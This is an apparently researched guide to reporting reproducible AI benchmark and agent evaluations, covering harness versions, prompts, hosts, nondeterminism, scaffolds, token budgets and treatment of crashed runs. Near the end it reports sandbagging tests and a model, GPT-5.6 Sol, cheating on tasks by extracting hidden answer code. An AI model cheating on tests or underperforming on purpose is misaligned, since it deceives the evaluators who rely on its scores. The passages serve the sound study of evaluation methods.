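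The log also records the sandbox type and its configuration file. That file may identify a container image by a label such as "latest", which the publisher can move to a new image at any time, whereas a digest always refers to the same image.

Local changes include any processing of the scores after the harness has finished. In *MMLU reproducibility issue*, ykoreeda (2023) ran the version of EleutherAI's harness that the Open LLM Leaderboard linked to, but could not reproduce the leaderboard's MMLU figure by averaging the subject scores. Hugging Face replied that it applied its own post-processing, which readers could not have learned from the harness's commit hash.

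Even careful organisations don't always pin the exact code they ran. Epoch AI publishes its task code and, for most of its own tests, item-level logs. But it says the published code is the same as or "extremely close to" what it ran, and that it plans to link each run to an exact revision in the future.

It helps to pin the harness in a fixed order. The tester first commits all local edits, so that the commit hash covers them, and runs a few items to check that the harness reads the answers correctly. The tester then turns on item-level logging, starts the full run, and afterwards compares the log with the plan. Inspect lets an operator change settings such as time limits during a run and records each change, so a report that gives only the starting settings could be wrong.

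### Changing harness in the middle of a series

A pinned harness also keeps its faults and gradually becomes outdated, so a long series of scores will probably need a new harness at some point. METR, a research nonprofit that estimates models' "time horizons", documented such a change in detail (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In January 2026, METR moved from Vivaria, a harness it had built in 2023, to Inspect, and enlarged its test from 170 to 228 tasks.

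With two changes at once, a new score alone could not show which of them mattered. METR therefore ran five models on the old tasks in both harnesses, and three of them on the new tasks in both. These are the time horizons in minutes:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
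| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | not run | not run |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | not run | not run |

The confidence intervals around these values are very wide. For example, the interval for Opus 4.5 on the old tasks in Vivaria runs from 104 to 1,285 minutes. The width mostly reflects uncertainty about what the results would have been on a different set of tasks. Both harnesses ran the same tasks, so overlapping intervals are weak evidence that the harness made no difference.

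METR used a paired t-test as a stricter check. For each model, it calculated the difference between the two harnesses on every task to check whether the average difference was larger than chance would explain. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. METR suspects these models were sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts, which changed along with the harness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a larger change in minutes than o3, but its average task-level difference was not significant.

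METR concluded that the harness explained a relatively small share of the changes in its estimates, and that the new tasks and random variation explained most of them. The new-task results support this, but the harness's effect on o3 depends on which tasks it is measured on. Changing the harness lowers o3's time horizon by 16 minutes on the old tasks but raises it by 3 minutes on the new ones.

METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Of the rest, some were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the scaffold, and others had been too far behind the leading models to affect the trend. METR had tested two models on the new tasks in Vivaria before their developers withdrew them, so the new series combines Vivaria and Inspect results. Anyone planning to change harnesses should test the old models on both while those models are still available.

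For models before 2023, METR attached the old estimates to the new series and said so. It also published the data for both series, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* labels them separately as 1.0 and 1.1. The labels matter because mixing values from the two series can distort growth estimates. In the January figures, the horizon grew 16-fold from the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to GPT-5 in the old series, and 59-fold in the new one. Taking GPT-4's value from the old series and GPT-5's from the new would give a 25-fold increase, which matches neither series.

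### Should everyone use the same harness?

A shared harness avoids a lot of duplicated work. Biderman and colleagues argue that no task is trivial to implement, and that implementing one well often requires asking the benchmark's creators what they intended. A shared harness also lets a tester describe most of a setup by naming a task and a version.

A bug in a shared harness can affect every lab that uses it. Version 0.4.12 of EleutherAI's harness fixed one bug that corrupted GPQA answers containing brackets and another that dropped the body of the question in RACE, a reading test. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute fixed two Inspect scorers that had given full marks whenever the cleaned-up reference answer was empty. Two labs using the same faulty version could get closely matching results that were both wrong, so their agreement would not be an independent check.

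However, public code lets outsiders look for faults. First-time contributors supplied the fixes for GPQA and RACE. An error in a company's private harness may never become known.

Uniform defaults can also favour some models. Biderman and colleagues tested models on ARC, a set of science questions, in two formats. In the "cloze" format, the harness scores the text of each answer, and in the MMLU format, the model chooses a letter from a list. Mixtral-8x7B scored 56.7% in the cloze format and 81.3% in the MMLU format. GPT-NeoX-20B's score fell from 38.0% to 26.6% because it failed to follow the MMLU format. A tester who used only one format would underrate one of these models. Developers may also train models to fit a popular default, as some did with the Open LLM Leaderboard's format, which could raise scores without making the models more capable.

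These examples involve older models, and the problem seems smaller for recent models on simple tests. Epoch AI reports that developers' GPQA Diamond scores match those from independent runs, even though popular libraries implement the test differently.

Weak elicitation is still a problem, particularly for agents, where the scaffold matters more than the rest of the setup. A harness that supports many companies' models often connects to them through one common interface, which may not support a model's best features. According to Epoch AI, the developer MiniMax reports scoring 23 percentage points higher through its own interface than through the common one on tau-bench, which tests agents that use tools while talking to a simulated user. MiniMax has an interest in the higher score, but METR's results for GPT-4o and o3 also show that moving to a standard harness can lower scores.

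As with Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, the shared harness is better for comparing models, and the developer's recommended interface is better for estimating the most a model can do. Before a release decision, a tester should run both and report the scores separately. If a result is surprising, the tester can look for a bug in the first implementation by running a few dozen items through a second, which takes little work.

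## Recording the prompt, the sampling settings and the number of runs

Pinning the harness keeps the tester's own software the same between runs, but the score also depends on the text the model receives, the settings sent with it, the service that runs the model, and the number of runs. These effects are easiest to see when the model gives one answer per item, as on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond.

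### The prompt

Around the start of 2026, Epoch AI compared how four libraries present the GPQA Diamond questions to a model. A system message is a standing instruction placed before the question.

| Library | Instruction | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness | Think step by step | None | 0 for hosted models |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | Think step by step, end with "Answer:" and a letter | Depends on the model | 0.5 |
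| OpenAI's gpt-oss code | Give the final answer as A, B, C or D | None | 1.0 |
| Groq's openbench | End with "Answer:" and a letter | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

Epoch AI tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss with different prompts and temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a gap of about 12 questions that was not statistically significant. Repeated runs with a single implementation varied by about as much. The test was too small to rule out an effect of a few points.

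Prompts can matter much more for small models. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested ten models of 1 to 7.6 billion parameters on the same 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a ten-choice variant of MMLU. It used four versions of the prompt, which changed the wording, the order of the instructions or the framing, or added three solved examples. The accuracy gap between a model's best and worst versions ranged from 1.4 points for Mistral-7B to 26 points for DeepSeek-R1-7B. The scorer read only the first character of each output, so part of the larger gaps may come from answers that didn't start with the letter of the chosen option.

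A report should give the system message (or "none"), the number and order of solved examples, and at least one complete prompt as the model received it. A template alone can mislead because other software may add text to it. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared inference engines, the programs that load a model and generate its text. One engine, Ollama, added a start-of-text marker even when set to leave the prompt unchanged. Removing the marker raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 8.3 points.

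### Temperature, output limit and reasoning level

Reporting the temperature isn't enough if the inference engine has other default settings that affect the score. By default, Ollama applies a repetition penalty, which makes the model less likely to reuse words. In tests by Pape and colleagues, switching it off raised the GSM8K score of DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, a small reasoning model, by 11.7 points. A reader given only "temperature 0, other settings at default" wouldn't know that the penalty was on.

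Some settings that testers request never reach the model. A personal blog post, tianpan.co's *The Deterministic Seed Your Eval Suite Set That Your Provider Quietly Ignored* (2026), reports that some services accept a random seed (the number that starts the random draws), discard it and return a normal answer. It also reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rejects any temperature other than the default. If so, the model can't be tested at temperature 0. The record should show which settings the tester requested and which the service confirmed.

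An output limit that is too low cuts the model off before it answers. According to Epoch AI, gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper test on GPQA Diamond, and some hosting companies allow fewer. The tester should report the limit and how many outputs reached it.

The reasoning level can matter even more, as Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed. The setting can also fail to reach the model. When Epoch AI accessed gpt-oss on Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts, the setting did not arrive correctly and all three levels performed the same. Reporting the average output length at each level helps catch this fault, since more reasoning should normally produce more tokens.

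### The model, the date and the host

A model's marketing name can cover several snapshots, so the record should include the exact identifier and the dates of the first and last requests. It should also include the API through which the harness sends requests. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer Responses API.

For open models, the choice of host can matter more than any of these settings. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond four times with each of a range of hosts. GLM-4.6 scored around 80% with Together and with Fireworks' own API, but below 40% with Mancer and AtlasCloud, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Epoch AI found several causes:

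- Hosts refused requests because too many arrived at once.
- Responses came back empty or cut off before the token limit.
- The real output limit was lower than the advertised one.
- Requests ran past the ten-minute time limit.
- Occasionally, the model repeated the same text until it ran out of tokens.

Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and counted those that still failed as wrong answers. Under this rule, a host whose model answers 80% of the questions correctly would score 40% if half the requests failed. The score gaps between providers therefore partly reflect outages. Newer models had more problems than established ones, and testers most want scores just after a release. Epoch AI normally resolves all errors before publishing scores on its own site. A report should state how many requests failed and how they were scored.

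Chance probably doesn't explain all the differences between hosts. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes a test in which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ran gpt-oss-120b on a mathematics competition 32 times per host and also found surprising differences.

Routing services make runs harder to reproduce because they can send successive requests to different hosts. *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, by Higton, Tucker and Barrie, shows that using an open model at temperature 0 does not make text classifications reproducible when the requests go through OpenRouter, although social scientists often hear that it does. The tester should fix one host or save the host's name for every request.

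Hosts may also run a quantized model, whose weights are stored in fewer bits. *HindsightBench* (2026) compared 4-bit and 16-bit versions of one 27-billion-parameter model with an 8-bit reference. On one measure, the 4-bit version stayed close to the reference, but the 16-bit version failed the stability check. Testers therefore need to report the precision even when it is higher than in the original test.

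### Why identical settings can give different answers

The same request can produce different text even at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most likely next token and so should produce the same text every time. The AI company Thinking Machines sent a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, September 2025). All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

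The differences start with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. With three significant digits, (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 gives 1.00, because each small number is rounded away when added, but 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) gives 1.01.

A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on traffic. The software on the graphics processors (GPUs) may add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, so other people's requests can change the rounding in the tester's own. When Thinking Machines used routines that keep the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test, these routines took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for a similar mode in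 another engine.

Tiny rounding differences can change which token a model ranks first when two are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case where the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one setup, but gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64% in another. Once one word differs, the rest of a long answer can differ too.

One study tested four models at temperature 0 in 12 setups, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. For DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B in a common 16-bit format, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the setups. AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.0 points. Calculating with 32-bit numbers reduced the standard deviation on AIME to zero but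 doubled memory use and running time.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of additions to the timing of parallel threads on the GPU. Thinking Machines disputes this because repeating the same matrix multiplication on a GPU gives identical results. If that is right, testers who control the server and the batches should be able to get exact repeats. The results in *Same Prompt, Different Answer* fit this prediction. In 4,104 experiments at temperature 0 with fixed seeds, models on the testers' own machines reproduced their outputs 95.6% of the time, against 22.1% for models behind an API. Fixing the seed can't remove this difference because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, the seed controls only the random draws.

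Even restarting the inference engine can change a model's answers. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, gave two models 2,400 multiple-choice questions. Restarting vLLM with identical settings changed between 0 and 0.92% of the answers, while restarting llama.cpp changed none. Quantization changed between 0.88% and 5.79%. These effects are small compared with the AIME results, probably because errors build up less in a single choice than in a long chain of reasoning.

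A stable score can hide such changes. On the full set of 31,275 questions, one 4-bit version got six fewer right than the original. But 436 answers had become worse, so about 430 must have become better.

Switching to a different engine can have a much larger effect. Pape and colleagues ran five engines and a reference implementation on the same GPU model at temperature 0, one request at a time. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B scored 78.5% on GSM8K with the reference implementation and 61.9% with Ollama. The extra marker and the repetition penalty explain much of this gap. Numerical differences remained after such corrections, and some changed GPQA Diamond scores by several points.

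Most engines gave exactly the same score with all 12 random seeds, even where scores differed between engines. Repeating a test on one engine therefore can't show how much the engine affects the score, so the report must name the engine and its version. But among 2,257 conference papers that ran open models locally and released no code, Pape and colleagues found that only 36% named the engine.

A provider can also update a model or its software without changing the model's name. The engine experiments used fixed local models, so they don't measure how often this happens or how much it matters. Pape and colleagues recommend repeating important tests and saving any system fingerprint, a code some providers return to identify the current configuration. Running the same few dozen items at the start and end of the test period is an easy additional check.

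### Runs, scoring rules and intervals

"Five runs" can lead to very different scores. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each item correctly on every attempt:

| Rule for five attempts | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Mean of the five runs | 60% |
| Majority vote (at least three correct) | 68% |
| Best of five (at least one correct) | 99% |

A report needs to state the number of items, the number of runs and the rule for combining the runs into a score. "Best of five" needs further explanation because it could mean several things, including that a second model picked one of the five answers or that the tester published the highest of five complete scores.

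The interval around a score needs the same care. For a single run with 77% correct on 198 items, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.77 \times 0.23}{198}} \approx 0.030$$

or 3.0 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 71% to 83%. If the model always answers a given item the same way, all of this uncertainty comes from the choice of items. A different set of 198 questions might have been easier or harder, and a thousand more runs on the same questions would not help.

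In practice, some answers vary between runs. For *n* items and *K* runs, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{items}} + \frac{V_{\text{runs}}}{K}\right)}$$

Here $V_{\text{items}}$ measures how much the chance of success differs between items, and $V_{\text{runs}}$ measures how much the result on a single item varies between runs. Suppose the model always solves 67% of the items, never solves 13%, and solves the other 20% half the time. Its expected score is still 77%, with $V_{\text{items}} = 0.127$ and $V_{\text{runs}} = 0.05$. Running each item ten times lowers the standard error from 3.0 to 2.6 points, but more runs cannot lower it below 2.5.

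An interval calculated only from the variation between those ten runs would be about ±1 point. One that also accounts for the choice of questions would be about ±5 points. The narrow interval describes how the model would score if it were run again on these 198 questions, and the wide one describes how it would score on other questions of the same kind. Readers can't tell from "77 ± 1" alone which interval is being reported.

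More runs still help when the answers vary a lot. Yuan and colleagues tested DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B on AIME with random sampling in a 16-bit format, and found that going from 16 to 64 runs reduced the standard deviation between hardware setups from 1.7 to 0.4 points. They recommend doing several runs with random sampling and reporting the mean accuracy, average answer length and error bars. For a tester who can do only one run at temperature 0, they recommend 32-bit precision.

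### When another model grades the answers

A grading model also adds variation. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) ran LiveMCPBench, a test of agents that use software tools, 23 times with the same model and setup. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. With that much variation, a five-point gap between two models tested once each is very weak evidence that one is better.

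Both the agent's steps and the grading standards changed between runs. For each task, the default grading code prompts a language model to list key points, then prompts it again to judge whether the agent met them. Both the list and the judgment can change from run to run, so the same work could pass under one list and fail under another. A tester can't tell from the 23 scores how much the agent and the grader each contributed to the variation. To separate them, a tester would have to store one set of agent outputs and grade it repeatedly, first with fixed key points and then with new ones each time.

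The record for a model-graded test should include the grader's exact version, settings and full prompt, and any key points it used. Naming only the benchmark can also mislead readers about which grader was used. For example, LiveMCPBench's default grader was GPT-4.1 mini, although the benchmark's paper recommends a stronger one.

The tester also needs to compare the grader's verdicts with human judgments. In a study by Vaghasiya and colleagues, three experts reviewed 95 LiveMCPBench results and agreed with the official verdict on only 69% of them. The paper also introduces a competing benchmark, so an independent check would be useful. Graders that use fixed rules need checking too. BFCL v4 uses a program to compare function calls and system states, and its official result differed from the experts' on 20% of 200 tasks.

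An agreement rate should come with the number of answers checked and separate counts of wrongly passed and wrongly failed answers. If 80% of the answers are correct, a grader that passes everything will agree with the experts 80% of the time without detecting a single mistake.

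## Reporting tests of AI agents: scaffold, budget, effort and failed runs

An agent works through many steps, running commands, reading the results, editing files and deciding when to stop, whereas a model taking GPQA Diamond answers each question once. Its score depends on the model, the scaffold, the environment the agent acts in, and the budget of tokens, time and attempts, so a report has to describe all of these.

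### Starting from the claim

The right setup depends on what the tester wants to show. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026), a guide for outside organisations that test advanced models, separates three kinds of claim. OpenAI calls the scaffold a "harness".

| Claim | Setup | What to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Strong elicitation: system A can do tasks of type X | The strongest setup a capable user would reasonably use | Scaffold, tools, elicitation guidance, budget, cost, time, and why the setup is a fair stand-in for the claimed capability |
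| Controlled comparison: A outperforms B | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with one shared scaffold or a set chosen in advance | The shared setup, cost, token efficiency and known limitations |
| Safeguards: A's protections withstand an attack | The strongest credible attack by the assumed adversary | Safeguard settings, attack strategy, scaffold and budget |

One test rarely supports both of the first two claims. Suppose agents A and B score 50% and 45% in a shared scaffold, but 55% and 65% in the scaffolds that suit them best. A is better in the shared scaffold, but B can solve more tasks when each agent uses its best one. Comparing A's 55% in its best scaffold with B's 45% in the shared one would support neither conclusion. OpenAI recommends labelling the result a system-to-system comparison if each system ran in its own optimised setup.

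### The scaffold

On SWE-bench Verified, switching the scaffold alone changes GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15, according to Epoch AI. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) looked at models that appear on the public SWE-bench leaderboard with at least two scaffolds and found a median gap of 15.6 points between a model's best and worst entries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which appears with nine scaffolds, solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks.

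Different teams submitted those entries at different times, so the scaffold may not explain all of the gap. Even when a team resubmitted the same model with the same scaffold, the results differed by a median of 5.4 points. In one case, three submissions with the same model and scaffold solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks, probably because the scaffold had changed between them. A report therefore needs to give the scaffold's version as well as its name.

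Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, ran a more controlled test. They gave three models the same 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, twice in each of three scaffolds:

| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

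Each model came first in one scaffold, but no leader was more than 2.5 points ahead of the runner-up, so chance could easily explain the changes in order. The gains of 8.5 to 13 points from the minimal to the full scaffold are harder to attribute to chance. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the scaffold caused 7.8 times as much variance as the model, but they had picked models with similar leaderboard scores and a minimal scaffold without retries or error recovery. Both choices raise the ratio, and the researchers don't claim that it holds generally.

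*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reaches a milder conclusion, that a new scaffold shifts the scores but roughly preserves the ranking. It argues that few scaffolds could lift a weak model above a much stronger one on a hard benchmark. The two results are compatible, because a change of scaffold usually won't reverse a large gap between models but may reverse a gap of two or three points at the top of a leaderboard.

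Zhang and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" that covers where the agent's code runs, which tools the agent has, how the scaffold shortens a long history, when it retries or stops, what it logs, how it checks the agent's work, and which actions need permission.

### Computing resources

An agent that writes software also needs memory and processor time. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, recommends an amount of both for each task. Container software enforces these amounts with a guaranteed allocation and a hard limit at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both the allocation and the limit to the recommended value, so a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt. Up to 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, and Anthropic's scores did not match the official leaderboard, whose sandbox provider tolerates temporary spikes.

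For Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), the company ran the same Claude model in the same scaffold under six resource configurations, from strict enforcement to no limit:

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement (1×) | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommendation (3×) | 2.1% | Within the noise |
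| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Up to about 3×, the extra resources mostly prevent crashes and barely raise the score, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond 3×, errors drop by another 1.6 points while the score rises by almost 4, so even if every prevented crash had become a success, more than 2 points of the gain would remain unexplained. Anthropic's explanation is that the agent can now use methods that needed more resources than it had before, such as installing large software packages or running tests that need a lot of memory.

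One task, which involves fitting a statistical network, shows how this favours some models. Some models begin by installing the standard Python data-science packages, and under tight limits the container runs out of memory before they write any code. Others implement the mathematics themselves and need much less memory. With generous limits, both approaches can work. The memory limit therefore affects what the benchmark measures as well as how reliably it runs.

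The effect depends on the benchmark. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, five times the baseline memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both the guaranteed allocation and the kill limit for each task. It also recommends that readers be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points until they know the configurations match. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, but did not measure this formally.

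### The token budget

A token limit determines how long an agent can keep working. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested agents on a cyber range, a simulated network that the agent has to attack. OpenAI's playbook reports that raising the budget in these tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and that performance was still rising at the highest budget. The playbook doesn't specify whether 59% is a relative gain or a gain in percentage points. A model that started at 20% would reach about 32% with a relative gain of 59%, and 79% with a gain of 59 percentage points.

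In its cyber tests, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens should then help about as much as going from 10 million to 100 million, with a tenth as many extra tokens. AISI cautions that its samples were too small to estimate the success rates precisely.

Other benchmarks respond differently. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far more tokens than published tests usually allow:

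| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

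The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems and varied widely between models. Gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that performance on these benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, extra tokens made almost no difference even though the usual budget is small.

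A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, because tasks that take people longer tend to take agents more tokens. AISI estimates the length of cyber task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the leading models, this length rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gain more from the larger budget, so the measured trend over the past year is about 60% steeper than with the smaller one. A chart of progress therefore needs its token budget in the caption.

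The number of answers an agent may submit also affects its score. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions per attempt and counted a task as solved if any of them was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it didn't. An attacker can often see whether an exploit has worked, but someone asking an expert question usually can't check the answer. The report should give the submission limit, the feedback, and whether the first, last or best answer counted.

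When success is easy to check, a low success rate can still matter. If an attempt costs $50 and succeeds 2% of the time, the expected cost per success is $2,500, which some attackers could afford. OpenAI recommends considering the expected cost per success alongside the success rate.

### Elicitation effort

The tester's own work also affects the score. In guidelines from March 2024, METR sorted an agent's failures into three groups. Spurious failures, such as those caused by a bug that cuts off the instructions, are easy to fix and are weak evidence of the agent's ability. Real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept, have no obvious fix. Trade-offs have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. For example, an agent that checks every step may avoid mistakes but run out of tokens.

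METR advised testers to fix spurious failures wherever they appear, but to use only a separate set of development tasks when working on real failures. Otherwise, testers may tune the agent to the test. METR described this advice as informed guesswork, since nobody had yet run a full evaluation this way.

Readers can judge the effort only if the tester records it. An entry for an invented test might look like this:

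| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | Two engineers, 60 person-hours in total |
| Prompts | 14 versions, all tried on 40 development tasks |
| Scaffold and tools | Three scaffolds tried, best one kept; command line and web browser |
| Fine-tuning | None, because the developer gave no access |
| Progress | Development score rose from 31% to 44%, including 5 points in the last 10 hours |
| Token limit | 10 million per task; 18 of the 59 failed test tasks reached it |
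| Test score | 41 of 100 tasks |

The score was still rising when the engineers stopped, and almost a third of the failed runs had run out of tokens. More work or a larger token budget would probably have raised the score, so the tester should report "at least 41% with this setup". If the last 10 hours had not improved the score, there would be stronger evidence of a plateau, but fine-tuning might still have helped.

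A weakly elicited score is a lower bound on what the system can do, because a genuine success shows that the system can do the task, while a failure may come from a poor prompt, a missing tool or a small budget. This doesn't hold if the successes aren't genuine, for instance because the model had seen the answers in training. A lucky run can also exceed the system's usual success rate.

A model could also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In a test described in OpenAI's playbook, the outside evaluator Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly. But in 52% of the samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, so the result is weaker evidence of how it would behave without that suspicion.

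METR also asked testers to declare that they knew of no easy way to dramatically improve the model's performance. Another team can check this declaration by trying to beat the score.

### Crashed, skipped and disqualified runs

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, solves 60, fails 30 and crashes on 10. The score depends on what the tester does with the crashes:

| Treatment of the 10 crashes | Calculation | Score |
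|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 60/100 | 60% |
| Leave out | 60/90 | 66.7% |
| Count as successes | 70/100 | 70% |

The first and last rows show the lowest and highest scores the agent could have got without the crashes. The middle row assumes that the crashed tasks were as easy as the others. Anthropic's experiment suggests that this assumption can be too generous, because most of the tasks that crashed under strict limits would have failed anyway.

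How a tester treats a crash should depend on its cause. If the tester's server went down, it is fair to run the task again. If the agent ran out of memory and a real user wouldn't have had more, the crash should count as a failure. The tester should set the rule before seeing the scores and apply it to every model. Rerunning ordinary failures inflates the score, because the agent gets a second attempt only at tasks it failed. If it solved 6 of the 30 on the second try, the score would rise to 66% even though the agent hadn't improved.

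Some testers have a reason to prefer low scores, such as a developer testing its own model for dangerous abilities. If exclusions and reruns significantly lower the total score, METR treats that as evidence of gaming.

Skipped tasks cause the same problem. OpenAI ran 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure trouble. Epoch AI uses 484 in its own tests, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. A model that scores 70% on 477 tasks could score anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500. Reports should list the skipped tasks so that readers can compare two models on the tasks both attempted.

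Even a clean run may not reveal that an agent behaves inconsistently. Researchers at Princeton, in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), point out that an agent with 70% accuracy may always fail the same 30% of tasks, or fail different ones each time. A company can assign tasks to people if it knows the agent will fail them, but it can't do this when failures are unpredictable. The researchers run each task five times and recommend reporting how much the results vary for each task.

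Disqualified runs can matter most of all. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR's estimate of Sol's 50% time horizon depends almost entirely on how the cheating counts:

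| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR considers none of these numbers a robust measurement. Counting a cheat as a failure assumes that Sol could not have solved the task honestly, which nobody knows. Leaving the cheats out removes all the data for several long tasks, and those tasks largely determine a long time horizon. Counting them as successes gives Sol credit for work it didn't do. Under METR's standard rule, the estimate also depends on how much of the cheating METR caught. For the earlier GPT-5.4, human review of the successes cut the estimate from about 13 hours to 6.

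A report that gave only "11.3 hours" would omit all this. Reports should state how the tester defined and looked for cheating, how many runs it affected, and the score under each rule. They should also include the agent's instructions, because METR believes their wording can affect how often a model cheats. METR also disclosed that OpenAI had to approve its report before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

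### A common scaffold or the best one for each model?

Like a shared harness, a common scaffold makes models easier to compare. Epoch AI warns that customising the scaffold for each model risks tuning it to the benchmark. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* uses one scaffold, Terminus-2, for every model. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) leaderboard lists mini-SWE-agent beside its top models and gives the cost, tokens and time per task. In September, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% at $1.29 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96.4% at $0.10. Claude Opus 5 therefore solved three more of the 500 tasks, at about 13 times the cost. The benchmark has known faults, but other leaderboards could copy the format.

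However, no scaffold is neutral. METR mostly uses two general ones: ReAct, a simple loop of actions and results, and Triframe, which generates several possible actions and picks the one it rates highest. In preliminary tests, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so choosing either as the common scaffold would favour one company's model. OpenAI's playbook suggests Codex CLI as a shared scaffold for coding agents. Codex CLI is open source, but OpenAI makes it and has optimised it for its own models.

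The best scaffold for a model isn't always the one its developer sells. METR (2026) compared its general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on its software tasks. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat ReAct for Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of the samples, essentially a tie, and Codex beat Triframe for GPT-5 in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed the estimate. One possible reason for the tie is that people normally use these products interactively, whereas METR's agents work alone. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, although there was no user to respond.

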